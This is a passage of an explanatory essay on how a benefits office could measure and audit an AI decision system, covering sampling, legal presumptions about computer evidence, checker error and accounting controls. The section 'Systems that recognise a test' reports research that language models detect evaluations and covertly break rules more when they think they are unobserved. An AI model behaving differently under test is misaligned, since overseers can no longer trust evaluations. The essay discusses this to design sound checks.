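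One possible remedy is to run several set-ups, accept the answers on which they agree and send the rest to a person. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no labels changed. But all eight shared 191 disagreements with the coders, and this remedy would have accepted more than half of the answers on which the default set-up disagreed with the coders. The set-ups all used the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

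The coders could also be wrong, or a question could reasonably fit two categories. In 2006 an MP asked the Prime Minister to support women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, while three other set-ups filed it under social welfare.

Any two of the default set-up's five unchanged runs disagreed, on average, on 2.78 per cent of labels. The alternative set-ups disagreed with the default on between 5.0 and 11.6 per cent. This suggests that the set-up matters, but the difference may not come from the set-up alone, because Yorke ran the repeats about five months later and the model may have changed in between.

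The errors were also unevenly spread. The eight set-ups gave 480 labels to the sample's 60 questions about public lands, and 440 of those labels (about 92 per cent) contradicted the human coding, compared with roughly 30 per cent overall. The errors affected the general picture less. The same five topics were the most common under every set-up, although the top two changed places under three of them. A researcher describing what Parliament discussed could tolerate errors that would be unacceptable if each label decided somebody's income. The experiment covered one task and one model, so its percentages may not apply to a benefits system.

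Losing a benefit because of a choice that nobody can justify seems unfair, though a defender of the system could answer that claimants have always depended on which caseworker opened the file. In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman accept that a decision is not wrong merely because it is arbitrary. They object to using one arbitrary system across a whole sector, where it can shut the same people out everywhere. Fifty caseworkers make different mistakes, so a claimant misjudged by one may do better at her next renewal, while a single system with a single set-up is more likely to repeat its mistake.

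### Evidence about a crowd

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether a high probability is enough to find against one person. L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 have paid. With no tickets or witnesses to show who paid, they sue one spectator for the entrance fee. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think the court should not find against him, and the same argument would work against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

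A higher percentage doesn't remove the difficulty. If only ten of the 1,000 had paid, many people would still object to a verdict based on the count alone, even though courts rely on eyewitnesses who are right less than 99 per cent of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the individual case. In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), she imagines a taxi forcing a driver off the road at night. The only evidence about whose taxi it was is that one company runs 60 per cent of the town's cabs. That share would have been the same whichever company's cab was involved. But if a witness reports a red cab, the cab's colour helped cause the report.

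David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012). A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. The belief that the spectator cheated is insensitive, because the seat count would have supported it even if he had paid. They argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not because knowledge matters for its own sake. If courts could hold spectators liable on the count alone, paying would give them almost no protection.

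Martin Smith's theory in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016) relies on what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim this kind of support if, given the evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If a witness reports seeing the spectator climb the fence and he didn't, something must explain the false report, such as a lie or bad light. If the evidence against him is only statistical, no such explanation is needed when he turns out to be one of the 499 who paid.

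Frederick Schauer doubted that general and individual evidence differ fundamentally. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. For example, a court believes an eyewitness partly because people in similar conditions usually see correctly.

### Does it matter that the system read her file?

A system might propose stopping a trader's benefit because most traders in her district fail their reviews. Thomson, Enoch and his colleagues, and Smith could all treat that as merely statistical evidence. If the system instead reads her bank statements and finds income above the limit, its output is more like a witness's report than a statistic about her district. Her earnings caused those entries. Had she earned less, the statements would have shown less, and the system would probably have proposed renewal. If she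 did earn less than the statements suggest, something must explain the difference, such as a loan that looked like income.

A learned system may use her district as well as her deposits, and the letter would look the same whether or not it did. The office can test for this by altering copies of files. The answer should change when only the deposits are altered to cross the legal limit, and stay the same when only the district is altered. These tests give evidence about whether the system as a whole depends on the right facts, which average accuracy does not measure.

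A system can be right about nearly everyone who qualifies and still have a poor record on the decisions that matter most. In the office's original batch, one stop in five was wrong, yet those 300 wrong stops affected only about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 48,000 households that still qualified. Far more households qualified than did not, so even a small share of them added up to many wrong stops. The office therefore needs to know both how often it stops benefits for households that qualify and how often its stops are wrong.

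Smith's condition may be harder for a learned system to meet. When staff can trace errors to a smudged scan or an unfamiliar bank's format, a wrong output calls for an explanation of that kind. If errors are scattered and nobody can find a cause, the supplier may only be able to say that the system gets one file in a hundred wrong, and the claimant's bad result looks more like a losing lottery ticket. The office can still use group statistics to choose which files a caseworker reads, since choosing a file is not yet a finding against anyone.

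### Breath tests

Courts routinely accept some machine outputs about individuals. In England and Wales, police test a suspected drink-driver's breath with a government-approved type of instrument. The instrument checks itself against a sample of known alcohol content before and after the test. The driver gives two specimens, and the prosecution must use the lower reading. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1988), the House of Lords held that a driver could challenge the instrument's reliability with other evidence, such as how little they had drunk.

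Type approval is system-level evidence, covering every instrument of the same model. The other safeguards concern one instrument on one night with one driver, so the court doesn't have to infer the driver's result from the model's average performance. A benefits system has no equally direct check. Staff can give it a test file with a known answer just before it runs the batch, but a correct result on that file doesn't show that it will handle the next trader's file correctly.

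### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred English criminal courts from admitting a statement from a computer unless someone proved that the machine was operating properly and that nobody had used it improperly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, advised against keeping it. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) argues that the commission was wrong to base its advice on simple breath-alcohol devices.

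Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* summarises the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, recounts how the Post Office relied on that presumption when it prosecuted hundreds of postmasters and employees for theft and fraud. The evidence came from its accounting system, Horizon, which showed shortfalls at their branches. Horizon was conventional software, not a learned system. Some of those convicted went to prison. Mr Justice Fraser found in a civil judgment in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

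During the civil case, an expert for the Post Office used the large number of branch accounts to argue that a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's losses. Fraser rejected the calculation. High average accuracy offers little reassurance here because prosecutions arise from accounts with shortfalls, which include the accounts where bugs created a false one. Suppose the system produces a million monthly accounts, bugs create a false shortfall in 100 of them, and theft creates a real shortfall in another 100. The accounts are right 99.99 per cent of the time, but if the Post Office prosecutes over every shortfall, half of the accused are innocent.

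The postmasters, like drivers, had a right to challenge the evidence, but that right was much less useful to them. Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption produces miscarriages of justice when rebutting it is unrealistic. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that the postmasters had to show how Horizon was unreliable without having access to it. The Post Office had access through its supplier, Fujitsu, but had no matching duty to disclose possible faults. A benefits claimant would face the same obstacle if the office cited its 99 per cent accuracy and she could not get the records of how the system had processed her file.

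The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the miscarriages to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, rather than to the presumption. It adds that changing the presumption could not stop people from misleading a court, and that requiring proof that every device worked could slow cases. The ministry suggests that reform might need to treat text messages differently from evidence that software generates. That is a better reason to have different rules for different kinds of computer evidence than to keep one presumption for all of it.

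PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes three tiers of scrutiny that would separate regulated, rule-based devices from complex probabilistic systems. A draft American rule, Rule 707, makes a similar distinction. According to CABA, a lawyers' association, the rule would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, but would exempt "simple scientific instruments". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules deferred the proposal in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

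In England and Wales, the ministry's call for evidence on the presumption closed in April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a milder replacement for the presumption. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if they thought nobody reasonably could, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's transcript shows that she withdrew this amendment too, trusting the minister, Baroness Levitt, to address the problem through court rules and guidance to prosecutors.

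Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the postmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described stricter practice abroad, including Germany's requirement that a system meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on its output. He told peers that criminal courts in such countries still functioned. He was willing to give the rule changes a chance, but said they would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system.

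The bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026), without Chakrabarti's clause. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included possible rules on computer evidence and on encouraging compliance with the existing conditions for admitting it. At its next meeting, the committee signed a set of amending rules. In a separate discussion of expert witnesses, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law (*12 June 2026 minutes*, 2026). The presumption about computers is also part of the common law, so new rules might help defendants challenge a system, for instance through earlier disclosure, but are unlikely to abolish the presumption.

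## How much checking does a claim of reliability need?

An office that cannot assume its system works has to measure how often the system is wrong. Staff have time to re-decide only some of the files, so the office needs to know how much a sample of a given size can show about the rest. Suppose first that the system does not change throughout.

### A sample with no errors

If staff draw *n* files at random, decide them again and find no errors, the true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a small sample can miss errors by chance. The chance that one file is right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that gets 5 per cent of files wrong has a 60 per cent chance of getting ten files right, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 59 right.

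The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. 59 clean files support a limit of 5 per cent, about 300 support 1 per cent, and about 30,000 support 1 in 10,000. At ten minutes a file, these checks take about 10, 50 and 5,000 hours.

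The size of the batch hardly affects these numbers, as long as the sample is a small part of it. Three hundred clean files support a limit of about 1 per cent whether the office sends 50,000 letters or 5 million, so a larger office can check a smaller share of its letters. But a limit of 1 per cent allows for 500 wrong letters in the smaller batch and 50,000 in the larger one.

### A sample with some errors

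Suppose staff check 600 files and find six errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.2 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of 600 would contain six or more errors only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper end it would contain six or fewer equally rarely. For a batch of 50,000 files, the best estimate is 500 wrong decisions, with an interval from about 200 to 1,100.

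The "95 per cent" describes the method. If the office drew a new sample every month and calculated an interval each time, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate in the long run. The official cannot tell whether this month's interval is one of the exceptions.

The audit discussed earlier found eight errors in 400 files, which gives an interval of about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent for the error rate. At the upper end, nearly 2,000 letters would be wrong. The original test found 100 errors in 5,000 files, which gives an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many files.

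### Choosing the pass mark first

Manufacturers faced a similar problem when they bought parts in lots too large to inspect in full. In acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, a plan sets how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow. The buyer accepts the whole lot if the sample contains no more than the allowed number of defects.

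Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate how often staff departed from a procedure, such as getting a second signature on a payment. They choose a tolerable rate, the highest rate of departures at which they would still rely on the procedure. They also choose a confidence level and estimate the rate they expect to find. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable one, the larger the sample has to be.

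Suppose the benefits office will tolerate an error rate of up to 5 per cent and wants 95 per cent confidence. Each plan in the table would pass a system with a 5 per cent error rate no more than one time in 20. The plans differ in how they treat a system whose true error rate is 2 per cent:

| Files checked | Errors allowed | Chance of rejecting the 2% system |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 70% |
| 93 | 1 | 56% |
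| 181 | 4 | 30% |
| 336 | 10 | 8% |

The smallest plan protects claimants from a 5 per cent system about as well as the largest does, but it usually rejects a system that the office would be happy with. Managers who knew this might dismiss a failure as bad luck and draw another 59 files. A second attempt would raise the 5 per cent system's chance of passing to nearly 10 per cent, and five attempts would raise it to about 23 per cent.

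The office should therefore decide in advance what it will do if a sample fails. Under Dodge and Romig's plans, inspectors checked every item in a rejected lot and replaced the defective ones. An auditor whose sample fails relies less on the procedure and seeks other evidence, for instance by examining more of the payments themselves. The benefits office could hold the letters, trace the errors to their causes, have caseworkers read every file that might share those causes, and check a fresh sample from the corrected batch.

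### Looking harder for the worst errors

A simple random sample contains few decisions to stop a benefit, as the earlier audit showed. Even a sample of 600 files would include only about 18 stops, and four errors among them would give an interval of about 6 to 48 per cent for the error rate. In stratified sampling, staff divide the batch into groups and sample each one separately. They might find 60 errors in 300 stops, four in 100 changes of amount and three in 200 renewals. The interval for stops would then narrow to about 16 to 25 per cent.

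That sample contains 67 errors in 600 files, or 11 per cent, but this rate doesn't apply to the whole batch, because staff deliberately made stops a larger share of the sample than they are of the batch. To estimate the errors in the batch, staff have to multiply each group's error rate by its size. That gives an estimated 300 wrong stops, 100 wrong changes and 690 wrong renewals, or 1,090 in total, about 2.2 per cent of the batch. Checking extra stops gives better evidence about them but leaves only 200 files for renewals, so the true number of wrong renewals could be anywhere from about 140 to 2,000.

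Risk-weighted sampling gives riskier files a higher chance of selection. A file that mentions serious illness might have a 1 in 10 chance and an ordinary file a 1 in 200 chance. To estimate the total number of errors, staff count each error found in the illness files as ten and each one found in the ordinary files as 200. If a high-risk group is small enough, staff can check every file in it. For example, if 40 dialysis patients are due to lose their benefit this month, a caseworker can read all 40 files in a day. That would catch a single wrongful stop that a random sample of 400 would almost certainly miss. Every other file should keep some chance of selection, because the office may be wrong about where the worst errors are.

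### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to fail so rarely that testing cannot show whether they meet the requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still leave a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

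Slower systems are easier to test because they handle fewer inputs in the same period. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing on the same measure, if each test took a tenth of a second. A computer can also run through a benefits system's old files quickly, but somebody has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the program. To support a limit of one error in a million, caseworkers would have to re-decide about 3 million files without finding a mistake. That would take about 500,000 hours, or some 280 years for one person.

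Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to continue without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system will run for a further period *t* without failing, after a failure-free period *t*₀, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without failing. If we count files instead of hours, an office that has checked 30,000 files without finding an error should give the next 50,000 only a 37.5 per cent chance of all being right.

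Other kinds of evidence help, but less than one might hope. If a supplier's method had met its target on all eight previous systems, similar reasoning would give a comparable ninth system a 90 per cent chance of meeting it. Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause errors most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

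IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. More of the doubt now concerned whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an answer is right. They denied having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Where that evidence falls short of a requirement, they would rather see an open political decision to accept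 more risk than claims that go beyond the evidence.

### What the formulas take for granted

The calculations so far require staff to draw files at random, not use files that the supplier picked or files whose claimants appealed. Missing documents can bias even a random sample. Suppose staff cannot re-decide 30 of the 600 files because documents are missing, and they find six errors among the other 570. Leaving out the 30 gives an error rate of about 1 per cent. If the system got all 30 wrong, the rate in the sample would be 6 per cent. The office should report both figures or find the missing documents.

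The simple formulas also treat each checked file as a separate piece of evidence. But a learned system's errors often come in clusters, for example because it misreads the payslips of one large employer. Clustering isn't a problem if staff draw files at random from a finished batch and want to know only about that batch. It matters if, for convenience, they pick 30 local offices and check 20 files from each. Files from the same office share employers and scanners, so each additional file adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between files from the same office, the 600 files provide only about as much information as 207 independent ones. If the check finds no errors, it then supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.4 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

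Repeating a test can create the same false precision. *READY or Not* points out that several runs of one case do not count as several cases.

The sample must also represent the cases the office will apply the result to. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. A sample from this month's batch represents this month's claimants, but next month a new employer's payslips could cause a cluster of errors. Even a representative sample can hide a high error rate in a small group, as it did with the market traders.

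### When the checker is wrong

An audit counts disagreements between the system and a checker, and the checker may be the one who is wrong. Suppose the system's true error rate is *e*. The checker catches a share *s* of its wrong decisions and mistakenly faults a share *f* of its right ones. The audit will then report an error rate of about

*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system gets 2 per cent of files wrong, and the checker catches 90 per cent of those errors but also marks 2 per cent of the correct decisions as wrong, the audit will show an error rate of nearly 3.8 per cent, almost twice the true rate.

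Checkers who see the system's answer first tend instead to miss errors, because their own judgement starts from that answer and may not move far from it (anchoring). If an anchored checker catches half the errors and faults no correct decisions, the audit will report an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 2. The zero-error bound also doubles, so 300 files in which this checker finds no errors support a limit of about 2 per cent rather than 1.

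Checking more files does not solve this problem, because it only measures the disagreement more precisely. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 cases and a careful checker mistakenly faults 1 per cent of its correct answers, the audit will produce about 100 false alarms for every real error. The quality of the reference standard therefore limits how low an error rate the office can measure.

The office can estimate *s* and *f* by mixing into the checkers' work some files whose decisions are already known to be right or wrong. It can then correct the reported rate by subtracting *f* and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. Many audits instead have a senior colleague settle disagreements between the system and the checker. This removes false alarms but misses any mistake that both made. To find some of those, the senior colleague should also re-decide a random sample of the cases where the two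 agreed.

Blind re-decision deals with anchoring more directly. The caseworker decides the claim from the original file, without seeing the system's answer, its score or any passages it highlighted. Somebody else then compares the two answers. This takes much longer than glancing over a proposed decision, but the office only needs to do it for the sample.

Even when the caseworker decides without seeing the system's answer, the two answers are not fully independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, the system and the caseworker may both misjudge a file with two years of irregular bank entries. If they make the same mistake, the audit will count the decision as correct.

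### Cases decided without the AI

A blind audit shows how often the system and the staff disagree, but not whether the office makes better decisions with the system than it did before. To find that out, administrative lawyers have proposed prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it sets aside a random selection of incoming cases for staff to decide without the tool. The agency can then compare the two sets of decisions for accuracy, bias and time taken.

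The random selection is essential. If the office compared branches that volunteered to use the system with branches that refused, it might credit the software with results that came from keener managers. The office should also run the system on the reserved files without acting on its decisions, so that each file has two answers. Otherwise 300 wrongful stops could cancel out 300 wrongful renewals, and the overall figures would look the same with or without the system.

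Reserved cases also provide a continuing supply of human decisions as claimants and circumstances change, keep staff in practice, and let an agency hold a contractor to a performance standard without seeing inside its product. But if the system is better than the staff, the claimants in reserved cases miss out on its benefits. Caseworkers who fear for their jobs may take unusual care over these cases, while those who like the system may rush them. People who have used the system for years may look only for the problems it usually flags, so the team should include some with long experience from before it was introduced.

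Human decisions are a baseline for judging an AI system, and they can be poor. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of US food-assistance denials in 2023 involved an improper decision or inadequate notice. An AI system with a high error rate could still be an improvement. The paper recommends that agencies measure human performance, wherever possible, before introducing AI and keep monitoring afterwards, because a test before launch can only partly predict how a system will handle real claimants.

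Ho and colleagues give the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, as an example of continuous checking. It records calls and reviews a random sample. For 2023 it reported that 91.4 per cent of answers about tax law and 89.2 per cent of answers about people's accounts were accurate. They warn against comparing these figures directly with a chatbot's, because people may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a person.

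### Using a second model to stretch the sample

Having people decide files again is expensive, so an office might want a second AI model to check all 50,000. If the office simply believed the second model, it would be relying on another unchecked system. "Prediction-Powered Inference" (2023), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, proposes a way to use such a model without trusting it. The office takes the model's estimate for the whole batch and corrects it using a random sample that people have also checked.

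Suppose the checking model flags 1,250 of the 50,000 decisions as wrong, or 2.5 per cent. Caseworkers re-decide 600 random files and find 12 errors, or 2 per cent. The model flagged 14 of those 600 decisions, or about 2.3 per cent, including 11 of the 12 real errors. It therefore overestimated the error rate by a third of a percentage point. Subtracting this from 2.5 per cent gives a corrected estimate of about 2.2 per cent.

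Adding the checking model to the caseworkers' results narrows the interval from about 0.9 to 3.1 per cent to about 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. Without the model, caseworkers would have to re-decide roughly 1,700 files to get an interval that narrow. Both intervals use an approximation that is rough when the numbers are this small.

If the checking model often disagrees with the caseworkers, the correction becomes more uncertain and most of the gain disappears, but the method still gives a valid interval in large samples. This holds only if the sample is random and excludes files the office used to train the checking model. The method also treats the caseworkers' answers as correct, so an anchored caseworker would bias this estimate as much as any other.

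### Systems that recognise a test

A test can mislead if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Conventional software has done this. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Language models can sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

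Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this in "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025). They gave models opportunities to break rules covertly and read the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Some of this reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered those passages, the models broke rules less often if the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often if it did not.

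These situations were artificial and designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so they do not show that a benefits system would handle test files more carefully than real ones. A narrow model that only scores forms probably cannot recognize a test. An office that uses a general language model to read letters and propose decisions has more reason to worry, especially if its test files have old dates, invented names or unusually tidy documents.

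Sampling from live work largely avoids the problem. The system decides every file in the batch before staff choose at random which ones to re-decide, so it cannot treat those files differently from the rest. The office should not give the system any risk weights, because it could use them to predict which files are most likely to be checked.

### Qualifying a system on held-out cases

An office that sends doubtful cases to a person needs to test the system and the referral rule together. *READY or Not*, from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems this way on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a chosen threshold would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would stand.

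If the system keeps a share *c* of the cases and gets a share *a* of those right, while reviewers get a share *h* of the others right, the overall reliability is

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The researchers chose each system's confidence level on half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other 375. The target was for 76 per cent of the final answers to be right, and a system qualified only if the 95 per cent lower limit on its estimate was at least that high. GLM-5.2 failed because its lower limit was 72.5 per cent, although its best estimate was 76.2 per cent. The other 15 systems qualified, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only because its rule sent every case to a reviewer.

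Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human work. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 got 72.8 per cent right on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5 per cent. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 had to refer 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

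The trial also showed why the second half of the cases was needed, because a rule that only just meets its target on the cases used to choose it will often miss on new ones. The researchers therefore required each rule to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half. Across a range of targets, 95 per cent of the rules chosen with this margin qualified on the second half, compared with 46 per cent of those chosen without it. A rule that failed could not be adjusted and retried on the same 375 cases, because the researchers would then have used those cases to choose it.

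No human reviewers took part in the trial, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of the referred cases right. They then calculated how low that figure could go before each system no longer qualified. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 68 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6-Luna needed 89 per cent. An office could measure its own reviewers' accuracy by having a second team decide a sample of the referred cases again without seeing the first decisions.

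The cases came from existing records instead of live work, and 76 per cent is far below what a benefits office would need. Even if a system and its reviewers got all 375 held-out cases right, the result would support a claim of only about 99.2 per cent reliability. At that rate, a batch of 50,000 could contain about 400 wrong decisions.

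## How do accountants rely on automated controls they do not re-test every time?

A sample audit shows how a system performed on one batch. The benefits office would need more than 800 hours a month to keep repeating its original test of 5,000 files, so it needs to know how long it can rely on an earlier result. Accountants have faced a similar question for decades. An auditor who gives an opinion on a bank's accounts cannot recalculate the interest on every loan, and testing the bank's software from scratch every year is expensive.

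Auditors reduce their work by testing controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. For example, software might block payment of an invoice unless it matches an order and a delivery note. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, an auditor of internal controls looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws that leave a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts going unnoticed.

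The auditor has to test a control directly, because finding no errors in the accounts does not show that the control works. There may have been no errors for it to catch that year, or another control may have caught them first. A benefits office would be making the same weak inference if it concluded that its system was accurate because few appeals succeeded.

### Testing once and carrying the result forward

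AS 2201 allows a shortcut for controls that are entirely automated. A clerk might check invoices carefully in January and skip some in December, but a program generally applies the same rule in both months. The auditor can therefore use a strategy called benchmarking, which works like this:

1. The auditor tests the automated control. This test is the baseline.
2. In later years, the auditor tests the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations.
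3. The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.
4. If the general controls work and the automated control is unchanged, the auditor may conclude that it still works, without repeating the earlier tests.

The controls in step 2, including change control, are called general IT controls. They matter because step 3 depends on records that someone could falsify. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB (2021), explains that a person with administrative access to an operating system may be able to override other controls, for example by using someone else's login details or running an unauthorised program. If an administrator could alter both the interest program and the log of alterations, a log with no alterations in it would not show that the program was unchanged.

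For step 3, the auditor can use a report showing when the company's programs were last compiled, that is, turned from source code into the version the computer runs. If the interest program has the same compilation date as last year, it probably has not changed. The auditor also considers how reliable that report is, how often the application changes, and whether the control corresponds to one identifiable program. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes are very unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers see or modify the source code.

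### An unchanged program can still give wrong answers

A program's results also depend on the data it uses. The standard's example is an application that calculates interest income from a table of rates. Suppose a bank has lent £400 million at 6.5 per cent, and the program calculates £26 million of interest for the year. The auditor tests this calculation, finds it correct, and establishes a baseline.

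The following year, an employee updating the table types 5.6 instead of 6.5. The program now reports £22.4 million, which is £3.6 million too low. Its compilation date hasn't changed, and it has multiplied the figures correctly. An auditor who looked only at the program would carry last year's conclusion forward and miss the mistake. The auditor also needs evidence about the table, such as who can edit it, whether a second person checks each edit, and whether the rates match those the bank approved.

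A control can also stop working because the transactions change, even if the program and its tables do not, much like drift in a learned system. AS 2201 gives the example of a control whose designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. It stops being effective once the company starts posting negative amounts, such as credits, to the account. For instance, a program might hold any batch of payments that totals more than £1 million. A batch with £1.2 million of payments and £300,000 of credits would total £900,000, so the program would let it through.

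### How long does a baseline last?

AS 2201 requires auditors to establish a new baseline "after a period of time", but does not set a number of years. Auditors decide when to do this by considering how good the general IT controls are, what they know about changes to the program, what other tests they have done, and how serious an error would be. They also consider whether the business has changed in a way that could affect the control, as it did when the credits appeared.

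Many other countries base their rules on standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISA 330* requires more persuasive evidence the more auditors rely on a control. It also lets them use evidence from earlier audits, for both manual and automated controls. They must first establish whether anything significant has changed, and asking the company is not enough on its own. If a change affects the earlier evidence, they must test the control again. Otherwise, they must test it at least once in every third audit. Auditors also have to test some controls every year, and they must carry out a current-year test of any control they rely on to address a significant risk.

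The international rule sets a maximum interval, which benchmarking does not. Three years would still be a long time for the benefits office, which would send 1.8 million letters between tests. Its decisions to stop benefits might count as a significant risk, and the office would then have to test them every year. An office could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum interval and testing sooner if something changes.

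Even when controls appear strong, auditors working under AS 2201 also carry out substantive procedures, which look for errors in the accounts themselves. They might recalculate the interest on some loans or ask borrowers to confirm what they owe. The equivalent for the benefits office would be to check every month that nobody had changed the system and to re-decide a sample of files.

On 5 August, the IAASB (2026) proposed relaxing its own version of this requirement as part of revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would no longer have to perform substantive procedures on every material type of transaction regardless of risk. They could rely on tests of controls alone if the risk before controls was neither significant nor towards the higher end of the range, and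 the controls reduced it to an acceptably low level. The draft also clarifies when auditors may use evidence from an earlier period, and discusses how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls. The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

### Relying on another company's controls

Companies often hire a contractor to run their payroll, and the contractor then operates some of the controls their auditors care about. It would be wasteful for every client's auditor to test these controls separately, so the contractor can hire its own auditor, known as the service auditor, to examine them and write a report that all the clients can use.

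AS 2201 distinguishes between two kinds of report. One describes the contractor's controls but includes no tests of them, so it provides no evidence that they work in practice. The other describes the tests and their results, and gives the service auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked during a stated period. Even with the second kind, the client's auditor has several things to check.

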